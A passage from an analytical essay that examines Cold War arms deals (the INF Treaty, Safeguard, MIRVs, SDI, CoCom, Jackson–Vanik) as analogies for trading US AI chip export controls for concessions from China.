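| Late 1981 to 1982 | No INF missiles on either side | 300 missiles and aircraft each in Europe by 1990, counting British and French forces |
| 1983 | Equal ceiling of 450, later 420, warheads worldwide | 572 fewer Soviet warheads if NATO deploys nothing |
| October 1985 | Zero, or the lowest equal limit | 243 SS-20s in Europe; 100 to 120 American cruise missiles for a limited time |
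| October 1986 to March 1987 | None in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, with zero still preferred | None in Europe and 100 each elsewhere |
| July 1987 | None anywhere | None anywhere, with shorter-range missiles included |

The Soviet side made almost all the changes in position shown in the table. Moscow also dropped its demand for compensation for British and French weapons. Bohlen and colleagues date that concession to Gorbachev's trip to Paris in October 1985, while Savranskaya and Blanton place it at the Reykjavik summit a year later.

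At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered an INF deal only as part of a wider package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. In the following months Soviet fear of the shield faded, partly because leading Soviet scientists doubted that it would ever work. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum urging him to separate the INF missiles from the rest of the package. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

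Gorbachev made a more painful concession in April, when Secretary of State George Shultz came to Moscow. The Soviet army was proud of its new Oka missile, which it had tested to a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Shultz wanted it included anyway and said that otherwise the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev agreed while his chief of staff, who opposed this, was out of the room. The decision meant destroying 239 missiles, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". At the end of May, an amateur pilot from West Germany flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

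In July Gorbachev accepted zero worldwide, and in August the West German government agreed to scrap its own 72 shorter-range Pershings. The negotiators spent the autumn on verification. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's missile bases and keep a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference in warheads was even larger, because each SS-20 carried three.

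### The case that strength worked

Until late 1983, Soviet leaders could reasonably hope that European protesters would stop the American missiles, which would let them keep their SS-20s without conceding anything. Failed talks would have suited them well. Once the Pershings arrived, failure meant living with accurate American missiles a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory, so Moscow had a reason to give up the SS-20s in exchange for the Pershings' removal.

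Soviet behaviour fits this account closely. Moscow tolerated the cruise missiles but walked out of the talks over the Pershings. In 1986 Soviet officials suggested that they might accept some cruise missiles in Europe but no Pershings. The US government put the Pershing II's range at about 1,800 kilometres. Soviet officials insisted it was 2,400, which would have let the missile threaten the leadership in Moscow with almost no warning. American specialists thought this fear exaggerated, but Gorbachev shared it. While preparing for a summit, he called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton.

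The final terms were also very close to NATO's 1979 demands. The alliance had wanted a purely US–Soviet deal with equal rights for both sides and proper verification, and the treaty provided all three.

Granieri thinks Reagan always saw arming and disarming as going together, whereas many historians treat his interest in disarmament as a conversion. In November 1981 a television interviewer asked Weinberger, half joking, whether the administration had always been "secret doves". Weinberger said the policy had always been to restore American strength so that negotiations could be effective. He later described the INF Treaty as proof that one could negotiate from strength.

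This is good evidence that the Pershing missile gave the United States leverage over a particular Soviet weapon, but weaker evidence about the effect of Reagan's military build-up as a whole. NATO approved the Pershings while Jimmy Carter was president, and could have stationed them without the rest of the military spending of the 1980s.

### Rival explanations

Of the four Soviet leaders who faced Reagan, only Gorbachev made large concessions. Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov answered with harsh rhetoric and a higher state of alert, and the ailing Konstantin Chernenko changed little. Knopf argues that if pressure alone had been enough, it should have had some visible effect on Gorbachev's predecessors. He adds that most experts on the Soviet Union believe the regime could have muddled through for at least another two decades.

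Gorbachev wanted to reform a stagnating economy and thought he needed calmer relations with the West to do it. The military burden he wanted to reduce predated Reagan's build-up, which Soviet spending never rose to match. Knopf thinks the build-up influenced Soviet thinking instead. In the 1970s Soviet leaders had believed that the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall direction of the contest, favoured socialism. America's recovery discredited that belief and made it easier for people with other ideas to be heard.

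Some of those other ideas already existed in the Soviet army. War plans for Europe called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation. By the mid-1970s, Savranskaya and Blanton write, Soviet planners had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel the advantage of their larger armies. They could not say so openly because party doctrine required every war plan to end in victory. Soviet officers therefore had reason to doubt the value of more nuclear missiles in Europe years before Reagan took office.

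The General Staff also drafted the plan that Gorbachev announced in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages. The drafters saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept, but if they did, the Pershings would go and the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would remain. Similarly, some of Reagan's officials had supported his zero option expecting the Soviets to refuse it. Each leader took his own side's proposal more seriously than many of the people who had worked on it did.

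Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, used the INF case in 1991 to ask whether "peace through strength" had ended the Cold War. In a later article, *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), he argued more broadly that the balance of power cannot explain the specific content of the change in Soviet policy. Part of that content came from Western arms control experts and left-leaning parties that had been in contact with Soviet reformers. "Common security", the idea that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened, was current in West German debates and in an international commission before Gorbachev took it up. On this view, pressure may explain why Moscow wanted a change, but not why it chose disarmament over retrenchment, repression or a new arms drive.

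Until 1983, Western peace movements encouraged Moscow to hold out, because it expected them to stop the missile deployment without Soviet concessions. But they also pushed the Reagan administration to negotiate earlier than it had planned and helped end official talk of winning a nuclear war, which had frightened Moscow. In a remark quoted on History News Network, Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

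The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's evident goodwill and wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev, while many of the president's advisers distrusted the Soviet leader. Knopf connects this with research on crisis bargaining, which finds that purely coercive strategies tend to harden the other side's position, and that the strategy with the best record combines firmness with a credible offer to return any cooperation. He also cites findings that pressure can discredit hardliners while they are in power, but undermine reformers if it continues unchanged after they take over.

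The documents on February 1987, when the treaty became possible, contain little about American strength. Yakovlev persuaded Gorbachev by arguing that, with an American election approaching and the Republican right growing stronger, Moscow should sign an INF treaty soon if it hoped for a larger agreement while Reagan was still president. Reagan was also in trouble at home. His administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, and by December 1986 he noted in his diary that 60 per cent of Americans thought he was not telling the truth. He needed a success, and Gorbachev's offer gave him one. The United States had missiles in Europe that Moscow badly wanted removed, but Reagan was at his weakest politically when he closed the deal.

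These explanations are compatible. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English argues that Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) explain the Soviet retreat by material pressures and give too little weight to the reformers around Gorbachev. Yet a reformer might have had less to change if the economy had been healthy, and Chernenko reached no treaty despite the same economic problems.

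### Without the missiles, or without Gorbachev

Bohlen and colleagues write that there would have been no treaty without Gorbachev, and that even with him Moscow would have had little incentive to give up the SS-20 if the American missiles had not arrived.

The second claim is harder to prove than it looks, because Gorbachev made other concessions without getting an American one in return. He dropped the demand over British and French weapons, and he later cut conventional forces unilaterally. He might have trimmed the SS-20 force as well, to save money and please the West Europeans. But his marshals fought him for six months over 239 Okas, and it is hard to see how he could have made them destroy all the SS-20s without an American concession to show for it. Even the Oka decision came after Shultz threatened to deploy a similar missile. Without the Pershings, Gorbachev would probably have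 made a smaller cut, later, and without a treaty that bound both sides.

Without Gorbachev, the missiles might only have brought the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Chernenko's government agreed to return in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, but Soviet positions did not begin to change until he had been in power for half a year. American firmness deserves much of the credit for the resumed talks, but the terms depended on a change of leadership that Washington did not cause and could not have predicted.

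McGuire's plan for chip controls relies on Beijing changing its mind once it falls far enough behind, but the Soviet Union changed its mind only after Gorbachev became leader. Bohlen and colleagues made a similar point in 2012 about a new deal with Moscow, observing that Vladimir Putin was not Gorbachev. The Chinese strategists who, by McGuire's account, blame Soviet concessions for Soviet decline also have little reason to recommend similar concessions.

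The treaty also took a long time, coming eight years after the dual-track decision and four years after the first deployments. McGuire hopes for a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months, which Washington would have to keep renewing throughout a negotiation as long as the INF process.

### Missiles compared with chips

NATO built a type of missile that the Soviet Union had and it lacked. In AI, the United States has more compute than China, and chip controls are meant to preserve that lead. China's position today is closer to NATO's in 1979 than the United States' is, because China is behind in something it considers important to its security and is building its own version.

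The analogy suggests a strategy for Beijing of expanding its chip production as fast as it can while announcing that it would accept a cap if Washington did. Washington would be in the position of the Soviet Union, which had been ahead, saw its advantage shrinking, and agreed to limits that required it to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The bargaining model also supports this strategy, since Washington accepts an equal share in that model only if it expects China to do nearly as well without a deal.

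One weakness of this reading is that the Pershing did more than fill a gap. From West Germany it threatened the Soviet heartland, whereas an SS-20 could not reach the United States. Moscow was responding to a new danger, and a supporter of using an AI lead as leverage could fairly argue that a much stronger American AI would put Beijing under the same kind of pressure. But the leverage would then come from fear of a specific capability, so the important question becomes what American AI could do to China, and the length of the lead in months is only a rough guide to that.

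NATO also made its terms clear from the start, so Soviet leaders knew in 1981 that NATO would not deploy its Pershing missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Washington made no such offer when it introduced the chip controls in October 2022, and McGuire wants to keep the controls out of the talks altogether. A Chinese official who wanted to end the controls by making a concession would have to guess which one. Supporters of relief as payment could fix this by stating which concession would end the controls, but under lead as leverage no concession would.

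The two cases also differ in what the United States would give up. Under the INF Treaty, it destroyed its own missiles. Military planners had never found a compelling reason for them, because a far larger number of long-range weapons covered the same targets, and Bohlen and colleagues think this made them much easier to give up. Lifting chip controls would give China a capability that American officials consider decisive.

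The INF Treaty also set its limit at zero. Both sides could live without intermediate-range missiles, so a complete ban gave them equal status without any quarrel over ratios. Nobody can do without compute, which also runs hospitals, banks and ordinary software, so a compute limit needs a figure above zero, and an equal figure would require the United States to give up far more than China. Moscow accepted larger cuts than Washington mainly to get rid of the American missiles. The equal outcome may itself matter more to Beijing, if Goldstein and Salib are right that it will refuse to be permanently second. It is unclear whether Washington would accept the larger cuts, as Moscow did.

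The INF Treaty is mixed evidence for Bell's worry that a government which has spent years denouncing its rival will struggle to sign anything with it. Conservatives who had backed the build-up turned against Reagan in 1987. *National Review*, one of his oldest allies, put "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover, and Henry Kissinger lobbied him against the zero option. The Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's long record of hostility to communism probably helped. A president who eased chip controls after years of supporting them might have the same protection, but one case is not much evidence for that.

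### The reply from overall superiority

Defenders of negotiating from strength can grant most of these differences and argue that the missiles only prompted the talks, while the wider contest with the United States moved Moscow. On this view, the Soviet economy was lagging badly, American technology was pulling ahead, and even a missile shield that might never work reminded Soviet leaders that they could not compete in advanced electronics. Chip controls then look more like American pressure in the 1980s than the Pershing comparison suggests, since they aim at the same sort of broad technological lead.

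Knopf's account of the correlation of forces supports this reply, as does the weight that Bohlen and colleagues give to Soviet economic decline. The reply also fits the mechanism in which strength corrects a rival's belief, here Beijing's belief that it can catch up.

But the reply holds only if Beijing sees itself falling behind. Gorbachev inherited an economy that had been falling behind for years, whereas Chinese AI developers had been catching up, judging by the record up to September 2026. Controls tight enough to reverse that trend might make the comparison apt, but supporters can't yet cite such a reversal as evidence. Soviet participants also dispute the original claim. Wittner reports that Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev and the long-serving ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin all denied that American military power had intimidated them, and Dobrynin wrote that Reagan's belligerence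 had produced the opposite of what Washington intended. They had an obvious interest in saying so, though Dobrynin's account matches Soviet conduct before 1985.

Overall superiority also doesn't explain why the INF Treaty came so much sooner than an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. The American economy and the Soviet leader were the same in both negotiations, but the treaty on long-range weapons was not ready until well into Bush's presidency, when the Cold War was already winding down. Disputes over missile defence were one reason. Another, according to Bohlen and colleagues, is that the INF missiles were dispensable. Each side could destroy all of them and still retaliate against a nuclear attack with its long-range forces, which made dramatic concessions possible. If both governments believe that AI will decide which of them leads the world, compute is much more like the long-range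 weapons, where superiority brought no quick agreement.

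## Weapons built as bargaining chips

The United States built the Pershing II, offered to scrap it and eventually did so. During the Cold War, American officials called many other weapons bargaining chips but traded away very few. *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 article in The Christian Science Monitor by a former participant in US–Soviet arms talks, calls the label "the surest sign of a weapon system in trouble". It reports that during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of 1969 to 1979, supporters of virtually every long-range nuclear weapon the Pentagon proposed used the label, and the Pentagon then deployed all but one of those weapons in quantity.

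Scholars also wrote about the subject, in Bresler and Gray's *The bargaining chip and SALT* (1977) and Einhorn's *Negotiating from strength* (1985).

### What makes a weapon a bargaining chip

In *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (1974), the political scientist Richard Hayes defined the tactic as acquiring or keeping forces to give negotiators something to bargain with. That purpose alone does not win a concession. The owner must be willing to give the weapon up, and the rival must want it gone. The rival must also believe that the owner will go ahead with the weapon if the talks fail and stop if they succeed.

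It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. Hayes pointed out that no sensible opponent makes concessions over a weapon its owner is about to abandon anyway, so the owner has to fund it, test it and defend it in public. Money and careers then become tied to the programme, and part of the public comes to believe that the country needs it. By the time the rival takes the weapon seriously, the owner may no longer want to trade it. Hayes saw the same thing happen with old weapons, when officials praised ageing B-52 bombers to get more in exchange for them and so made the bombers harder to retire.

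Amy Woolf's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020) finds a related contradiction in accounts of American missile defence around 1970. Some cite it as proof of firm American commitment and others as something Washington could do without, and Woolf doubts that one weapon could be both.

### The atomic monopoly

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Under his plan an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban the bomb and destroy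 existing stocks before setting up controls. The commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

Moscow wanted the American atomic monopoly to end. But it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own atomic project while the Americans still had bombs, then trust them to give the bombs up later. Truman was also wary of disarming, and told Baruch that July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

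Moscow could also end the monopoly by building its own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years later. The American lead was total, and it made the Soviet Union work faster. Washington had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and did little to make its lead frightening, which a defender of negotiating from strength could cite in reply. But a larger arsenal would have given Stalin even more reason to want his own.

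### Safeguard

The exception on the Monitor's list was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a network of radars and interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence. Moscow refused. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, David Cooper (2025) argues that it probably did so because it was behind in missiles but catching up, and seemed to be ahead in defences. The deal would have kept it behind in missiles and removed its apparent lead in defences. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, makes the fullest recent case for building weapons to gain leverage.

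Johnson's administration then announced a thin defence of American cities, supposedly against China. In 1969 Richard Nixon redirected it to protect missile and bomber bases and renamed it Safeguard. Many senators doubted that it would work against a Soviet first strike. That August an amendment to deny it funds failed only because Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. In 1970 the administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in SALT. Some members of Congress replied that research money would give the negotiators enough to bargain with. Others said the negotiators would have nothing to offer without a commitment to deploy the system. The second group prevailed, and Safeguard survived.

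The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished one site in North Dakota, ran it briefly and closed it because it was not worth the cost. In Hayes's view, Congress would probably never have paid for a full system, so Washington gave up little. In return, Moscow agreed to stop adding launchers for its long-range missiles, when it seems to have preferred testing better missiles to building more.

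Safeguard comes closest to the definition, but we can't be sure it influenced Moscow. Woolf thinks Soviet leaders probably knew how little support the program had in Congress and may have discounted it. They may also have doubted that missile defence was feasible or affordable. Cooper answers that Moscow refused even to discuss the subject in 1967 but signed a treaty five years later, after Washington had decided to develop and deploy a system. He calls the evidence circumstantial, and neither he nor Woolf cites a Soviet document on the decision.

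Cooper's own account suggests another explanation. If Moscow refused a freeze in 1967 because it was behind in missiles, that reason no longer applied by 1972, when it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. On that reading, the treaty became possible because the American lead in missiles had disappeared.

### MIRVs

While Congress argued about Safeguard, the Pentagon was perfecting a much more useful weapon, the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. They were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm any missile defence. The United States first deployed them in 1970, when SALT was already under way.

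Each side proposed a MIRV ban that the other could not accept. The Americans insisted on inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets wanted to forbid production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let them catch up on the technology. According to Hayes, the chance for a ban disappeared quickly because satellites and radars could observe a test but could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. Once the Americans had finished testing, Moscow could not check whether they were keeping a ban, and would not accept one.

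According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the SALT I agreements of 1972 limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States did. A speaker quoted in *Reflections the SALT Process* later said that both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

Washington came to regret this. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s American planners feared that the biggest, the SS-18, could destroy their land-based missiles in a first strike. Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser during SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The American lead lasted about five years, and the United States then spent the 1980s building new missiles partly to persuade Moscow to give up its MIRVed ones.

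### Cruise missiles

In 1973 Kissinger pressed a reluctant Pentagon to develop long-range cruise missiles so that he would have more to trade in the second round of SALT. Within a few years the armed services had found uses for them on bombers, ships, submarines and trucks, and Kissinger reportedly complained that the military had fallen in love with them.

Cruise missiles were also hard to limit, because nobody could reliably tell a missile's range or warhead type from the outside. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles against a ceiling. A protocol banned deploying long-range versions on land and at sea, but it was due to expire at the end of 1981, before the United States had any ready to deploy. The Senate never approved the treaty. By the end of 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to a contributor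 to The Christian Science Monitor, who expected the Soviets to follow.

The truck-launched version eventually became a bargaining chip. NATO deployed it in Europe alongside the Pershing II, and Washington scrapped it under the INF Treaty while keeping the versions on aircraft and ships. This version mattered least to the American armed forces, and its deployment came with an explicit offer to withdraw it.

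### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan announced his missile shield programme in March 1983 and never offered to trade it. But in October 1985, as the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* records, the Soviet Union proposed cutting long-range nuclear forces by half if the United States stopped the programme. Gorbachev raised the idea again at Reykjavik a year later, and Reagan again refused.

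Reagan's supporters thought he was right to keep the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) at Reykjavik. Two days after the summit, Colin Gray (1986) argued in *Arms Control Lives Because We Kept SDI as Leverage* that the programme gave Washington enormous leverage because it threatened to make Soviet missiles less useful in a way that Moscow suspected it could not counter. By then the programme had its own constituency. A 1985 Heritage Foundation paper, the thirteenth in a series on strategic defence, had said that Americans who wanted Reagan to accept the Soviet approach were relying on discredited ideas.

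Historians can check the claims about this programme, unlike the others, against Soviet papers. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the files of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig found that Soviet estimates did not specifically consider the shield until about 1985, after Moscow had agreed to resume talks, and that Moscow returned to them with much the same positions it had held in 1983.

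In July 1985 the Soviet government approved its own large programme of missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and arms designers had relabelled them to secure funding, though the programme looked like an expensive race to match the Americans. Its showpiece, a laser spacecraft, flew in May 1987 without a working weapon and failed to reach orbit.

Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for cheaper ways to defeat an American missile shield. By July 1987 the ministries had designed faster-burning missiles, decoys, gliding warheads and rockets to attack the shield's satellites, mostly with proven technology. Podvig concludes that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to the shield, which they did later that year. The Soviet Union never deployed the measures designed for its missiles.

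The October 1985 proposal seems to contradict Podvig's claim that Moscow never considered trading its missiles for limits on the shield. He argues that Soviet leaders already wanted to cut their missiles but thought it unsafe to do so while the United States was building defences. Either way, Reagan could probably have obtained deep cuts in the mid-1980s by agreeing to restrict a research programme. By the time Moscow stopped asking for restrictions, the programme had lost most of its value as a bargaining chip.

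Podvig also describes a Soviet bargaining chip that fits Hayes's prediction that one side's chips lead the other to create its own. In 1989 and 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry tried several times to cancel an anti-satellite rocket, hoping to improve its negotiating position. The arms industry saved the rocket by arguing that the country would need it against American satellites or as leverage in the talks. The system entered service in April 1991, and the military retired it in August 1993 without trading it for anything.

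### Why Washington traded some weapons and kept others

| Weapon | Would Washington give it up? | Did Moscow want it gone? | Did Moscow believe the offer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | Only after controls were working | Yes | No | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | Yes | Probably | Probably, though it may have doubted that Congress would keep paying | Both sides accepted tight limits |
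| MIRVs, 1970–72 | Not on terms Moscow could accept | Yes | Washington made no acceptable offer | No limits; Soviet MIRVs about five years later |
| Cruise missiles, 1973–79 | At first, then less and less | Yes | Unclear | Weak limits; truck-launched version scrapped after 1987 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No | Yes, until about 1987 | Washington made no offer | Moscow dropped its demand |

Moscow's wishes do little to explain these results, since it wanted all five gone or restricted. The main differences were on the American side.

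Safeguard had few committed backers. Congress nearly cancelled it, its purpose kept changing, and the armed forces had better uses for the money. By contrast, both the air force and the navy supported the MIRV programme, and the shield had a president who believed in it. These cases suggest that a government can most easily trade a weapon its own legislature barely agrees to fund, which is also the one its rival has least reason to fear. Hayes found the same pattern in the Washington Naval Conference of 1922. The United States gave up battleships that Congress was unlikely to pay for, Britain scrapped ships that were largely obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling above the size of its existing fleet.

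In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting the new MX missile into vulnerable silos, partly so that Washington could trade it for cuts in the Soviet SS-18. One member of the House called the prospect of a trade "the only decent argument the administration has" for the MX. Yet Woolf finds no evidence that Reagan's officials planned to cancel the missile, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on long-range weapons did not require them to. The United States offered the MX only in START II, signed in January 1993, when the Pentagon had lost interest in it.

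Whether the rival was about to catch up explains less. The United States kept its MIRVs even though its lead would soon disappear, which should have made a trade more attractive. Officials who benefit from a lead can always find reasons to keep it, and the rival has little wish to accept a ban that leaves the other side with the only tested weapon. The time to trade MIRVs was before the tests, when neither side had a lead.

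The argument about chip controls has two versions. Only the one that offers relief from the controls in exchange for concessions treats them as a bargaining chip, and it depends on the controls' domestic supporters being willing to give them up.

### Weapons that improved a deal without being part of it

Supporters of the build-ups can accept all this and still argue that a weapon can change what the rival expects from a failed negotiation even if nobody trades it. This is the first mechanism in the bargaining model. MIRVs may have helped to produce the ABM Treaty in this way, even though Washington kept them. Cooper argues that they shifted the advantage decisively from defence to attack, and a country that can no longer hope to stop incoming warheads loses little by limiting its interceptors.

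Reagan's build-up is the larger example. START halved the number of warheads on the SS-18s, which had been Washington's main aim, and set equal ceilings for both countries. Cooper stresses that events went as Reagan's officials had predicted when they asked Congress for the money. The chief American negotiator told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted concern about the cost of keeping up. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), James Cameron judges the treaty a triumph for Washington's idea of a stable nuclear balance rather than a compromise between the two sides' views. His judgement is evidence that the terms were favourable, but it doesn't show how much the weapons contributed to them.

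Woolf thinks the timing doesn't fit. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and the START talks made progress only after the increases stopped. The talks then took until 1991, partly because the negotiators had to agree on limits and counting rules for all the new American weapons. Cooper says she focuses too narrowly on spending. He adds that Moscow agreed to return to the talks before Gorbachev took power, and that Gorbachev cannot explain a treaty signed in 1972. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the untraded weapons brought about the terms.

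Cooper also credits START with the cancellation of two mobile missiles, a rail-based MX and the smaller Midgetman. But the treaty limited mobile missiles without banning them, and President Bush announced the cancellations in 1991 and 1992, after signing it. The cancellations look more like savings at the end of the Cold War than concessions Moscow had negotiated.

Woolf accepts one case in which strength clearly produced good terms. Russia was close to financial collapse when it signed START II, and it agreed to scrap every SS-18 in less than a year of talks. But Russian officials complained at once that their country could not afford to rebuild its forces in the form the treaty required, and NATO's expansion and its war over Kosovo reminded them of their weakness. The treaty never took effect. Russia abandoned it and kept its heavy missiles after the United States withdrew from the ABM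 Treaty in 2002, which ended the one clear trade of the SALT years.

Even Cooper's argument gives limited support for widening an American lead in AI. He wants the United States to build weapons where Russia or China has moved ahead, so that neither expects to win a race and both prefer a balance. He treats pursuing nuclear superiority as a separate choice that "would all but rule out any prospect" of cooperative arms control. He also expects a rival that sees its weakness as temporary to negotiate stubbornly, as Moscow did in 1967, and he thinks China sees its weakness that way today.

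## Withheld technology as something to trade

Chip controls withhold a product that China wants to buy, so their nearest precedents are embargoes and sanctions, rather than Safeguard and the Pershing II, which were weapons that Washington built and then offered to give up. Washington has offered Moscow, Beijing and Tehran relief from such measures in return for concessions, with mixed results.

### Withholding compared with building

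The INF Treaty removed a threat to Moscow, whereas an agreement easing the chip controls would give China a benefit it now lacks.

Withheld technology loses bargaining value as the rival's substitutes improve, whereas a threat keeps its value until the rival finds a defence. A withheld product is worth only the difference between the import and the best substitute the rival can make or buy elsewhere. In the earlier example of a deadlock, access to American chips was worth 0.15 to China's ordinary economy, just enough to make a deal possible. If Chinese chips replaced a fifth of that value, access would be worth 0.12. Beijing would then insist on a share of at least 0.18, while Washington would still concede no more than 0.17, so no deal would be possible.

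Domestic lobbies also push in opposite directions on weapons and embargoes. The armed services defended MIRVs, and a government may find such a weapon too popular to give up. Exporters lose money under an embargo and press their government to end it whether or not the rival has conceded anything, so the government may lift it before getting a concession in return.

A deal is easier to enforce when a country offers to sell a product it has withheld than when it offers to scrap a missile. If the other side cheats, a supplier can stop shipping, whereas a country that has scrapped its missile has nothing left to withdraw. But the buyer knows that the supplier could also stop for any other reason, so it will value the offer less and will probably go on developing its own version.

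### CoCom

Before the chip controls, the largest programme of technology denial was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies used it for more than forty years to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and, later, China.

Washington never traded away the CoCom embargo for arms limits. In SALT I, the INF Treaty and START, each side accepted limits on its weapons in return for limits on the other's, and none of these agreements eased the embargo. In the summer of 1987, while negotiators were finishing the INF Treaty, the US Senate voted to punish the Japanese company Toshiba because a subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter.

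The embargo loosened when the reason for it faded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), a history of US sanctions, CoCom's members cut their list of controlled goods in September 1991, eased the rules on telecommunications equipment in January 1994 and dissolved the committee that March. In December 1995, 28 countries, including Russia, agreed on a looser successor.

The CoCom embargo was poorly suited to bargaining. Its members decided by consensus, so Washington could not offer relief without its allies' agreement. They had also never told Moscow what concession would end the embargo, because they wanted to slow Soviet weapons development rather than win concessions. The embargo helped keep Soviet electronics behind, and that backwardness weighed on Gorbachev, so a supporter of using a technological lead as leverage could still call it a success. But any such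 success came without an offer to lift the embargo, so it sets no precedent for trading relief for concessions.

Washington did ease trade restrictions to reward China for opposing the Soviet Union, but it asked for no limit on Chinese forces. The United States had banned all trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Richard Nixon reopened trade in non-strategic goods in 1971 and moved China into a less restricted export category just before his visit in February 1972. Washington loosened the restrictions further in the 1980s. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress told the administration to oppose any further easing of CoCom's rules for China.

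### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods ordinary tariff rates, or most-favoured-nation status. That year Moscow imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* describes as an attempt to stop a brain drain. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment denying ordinary tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

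The pressure worked at first. Soviet leaders offered exemptions from the tax and then set it aside as the trade bill neared passage, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had been negotiating quietly for more exit visas. But in October 1974 Jackson published his correspondence with Kissinger and named 60,000 visas a year as his benchmark. Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had made any such promise.

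Kissinger kept the letter private. He testified on the amendment before the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December, and Congress learned of the letter only on 18 December, when the Soviet news agency TASS published it. President Gerald Ford signed the trade act on 3 January 1975. On 14 January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the 1972 agreement into force.

Historians usually blame the Jackson-Vanik amendment for Moscow's repudiation of its trade pact with the United States, and Moscow complained of interference in its internal affairs. *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*, from the Jewish news agency JTA, reports a letter to the West in which more than a hundred Soviet Jews instead blamed a limit on credits. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added the limit late in the debate, out of anger at Soviet conduct during the 1973 Middle East war. It capped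 government loans at $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more, according to JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. On either account, Washington changed the terms after Moscow had begun to make concessions, since Jackson had turned a quiet understanding on emigration into a public quota and Stevenson had limited the credits Moscow would get in return.

Moscow would also have made its concession in public for an insecure reward. Under the act, the president had to report to Congress that he had received assurances about emigration, and either chamber then had 90 legislative days to veto the trade agreement, according to a paper in the Ford Library. After that, the president had to renew the waiver every year, and Congress could review it each time.

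Soviet emigration fell by more than half between 1973 and 1975. George H. W. Bush waived the Jackson-Vanik amendment for Moscow in December 1990, after Gorbachev had allowed freer emigration for his own reasons.

The same law gave Washington leverage over China, which had received normal tariff rates since 1980 under annual waivers. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made the following year's renewal depend on Chinese progress on human rights, including the release of political prisoners. A year later he renewed the waiver and dropped the human rights condition.

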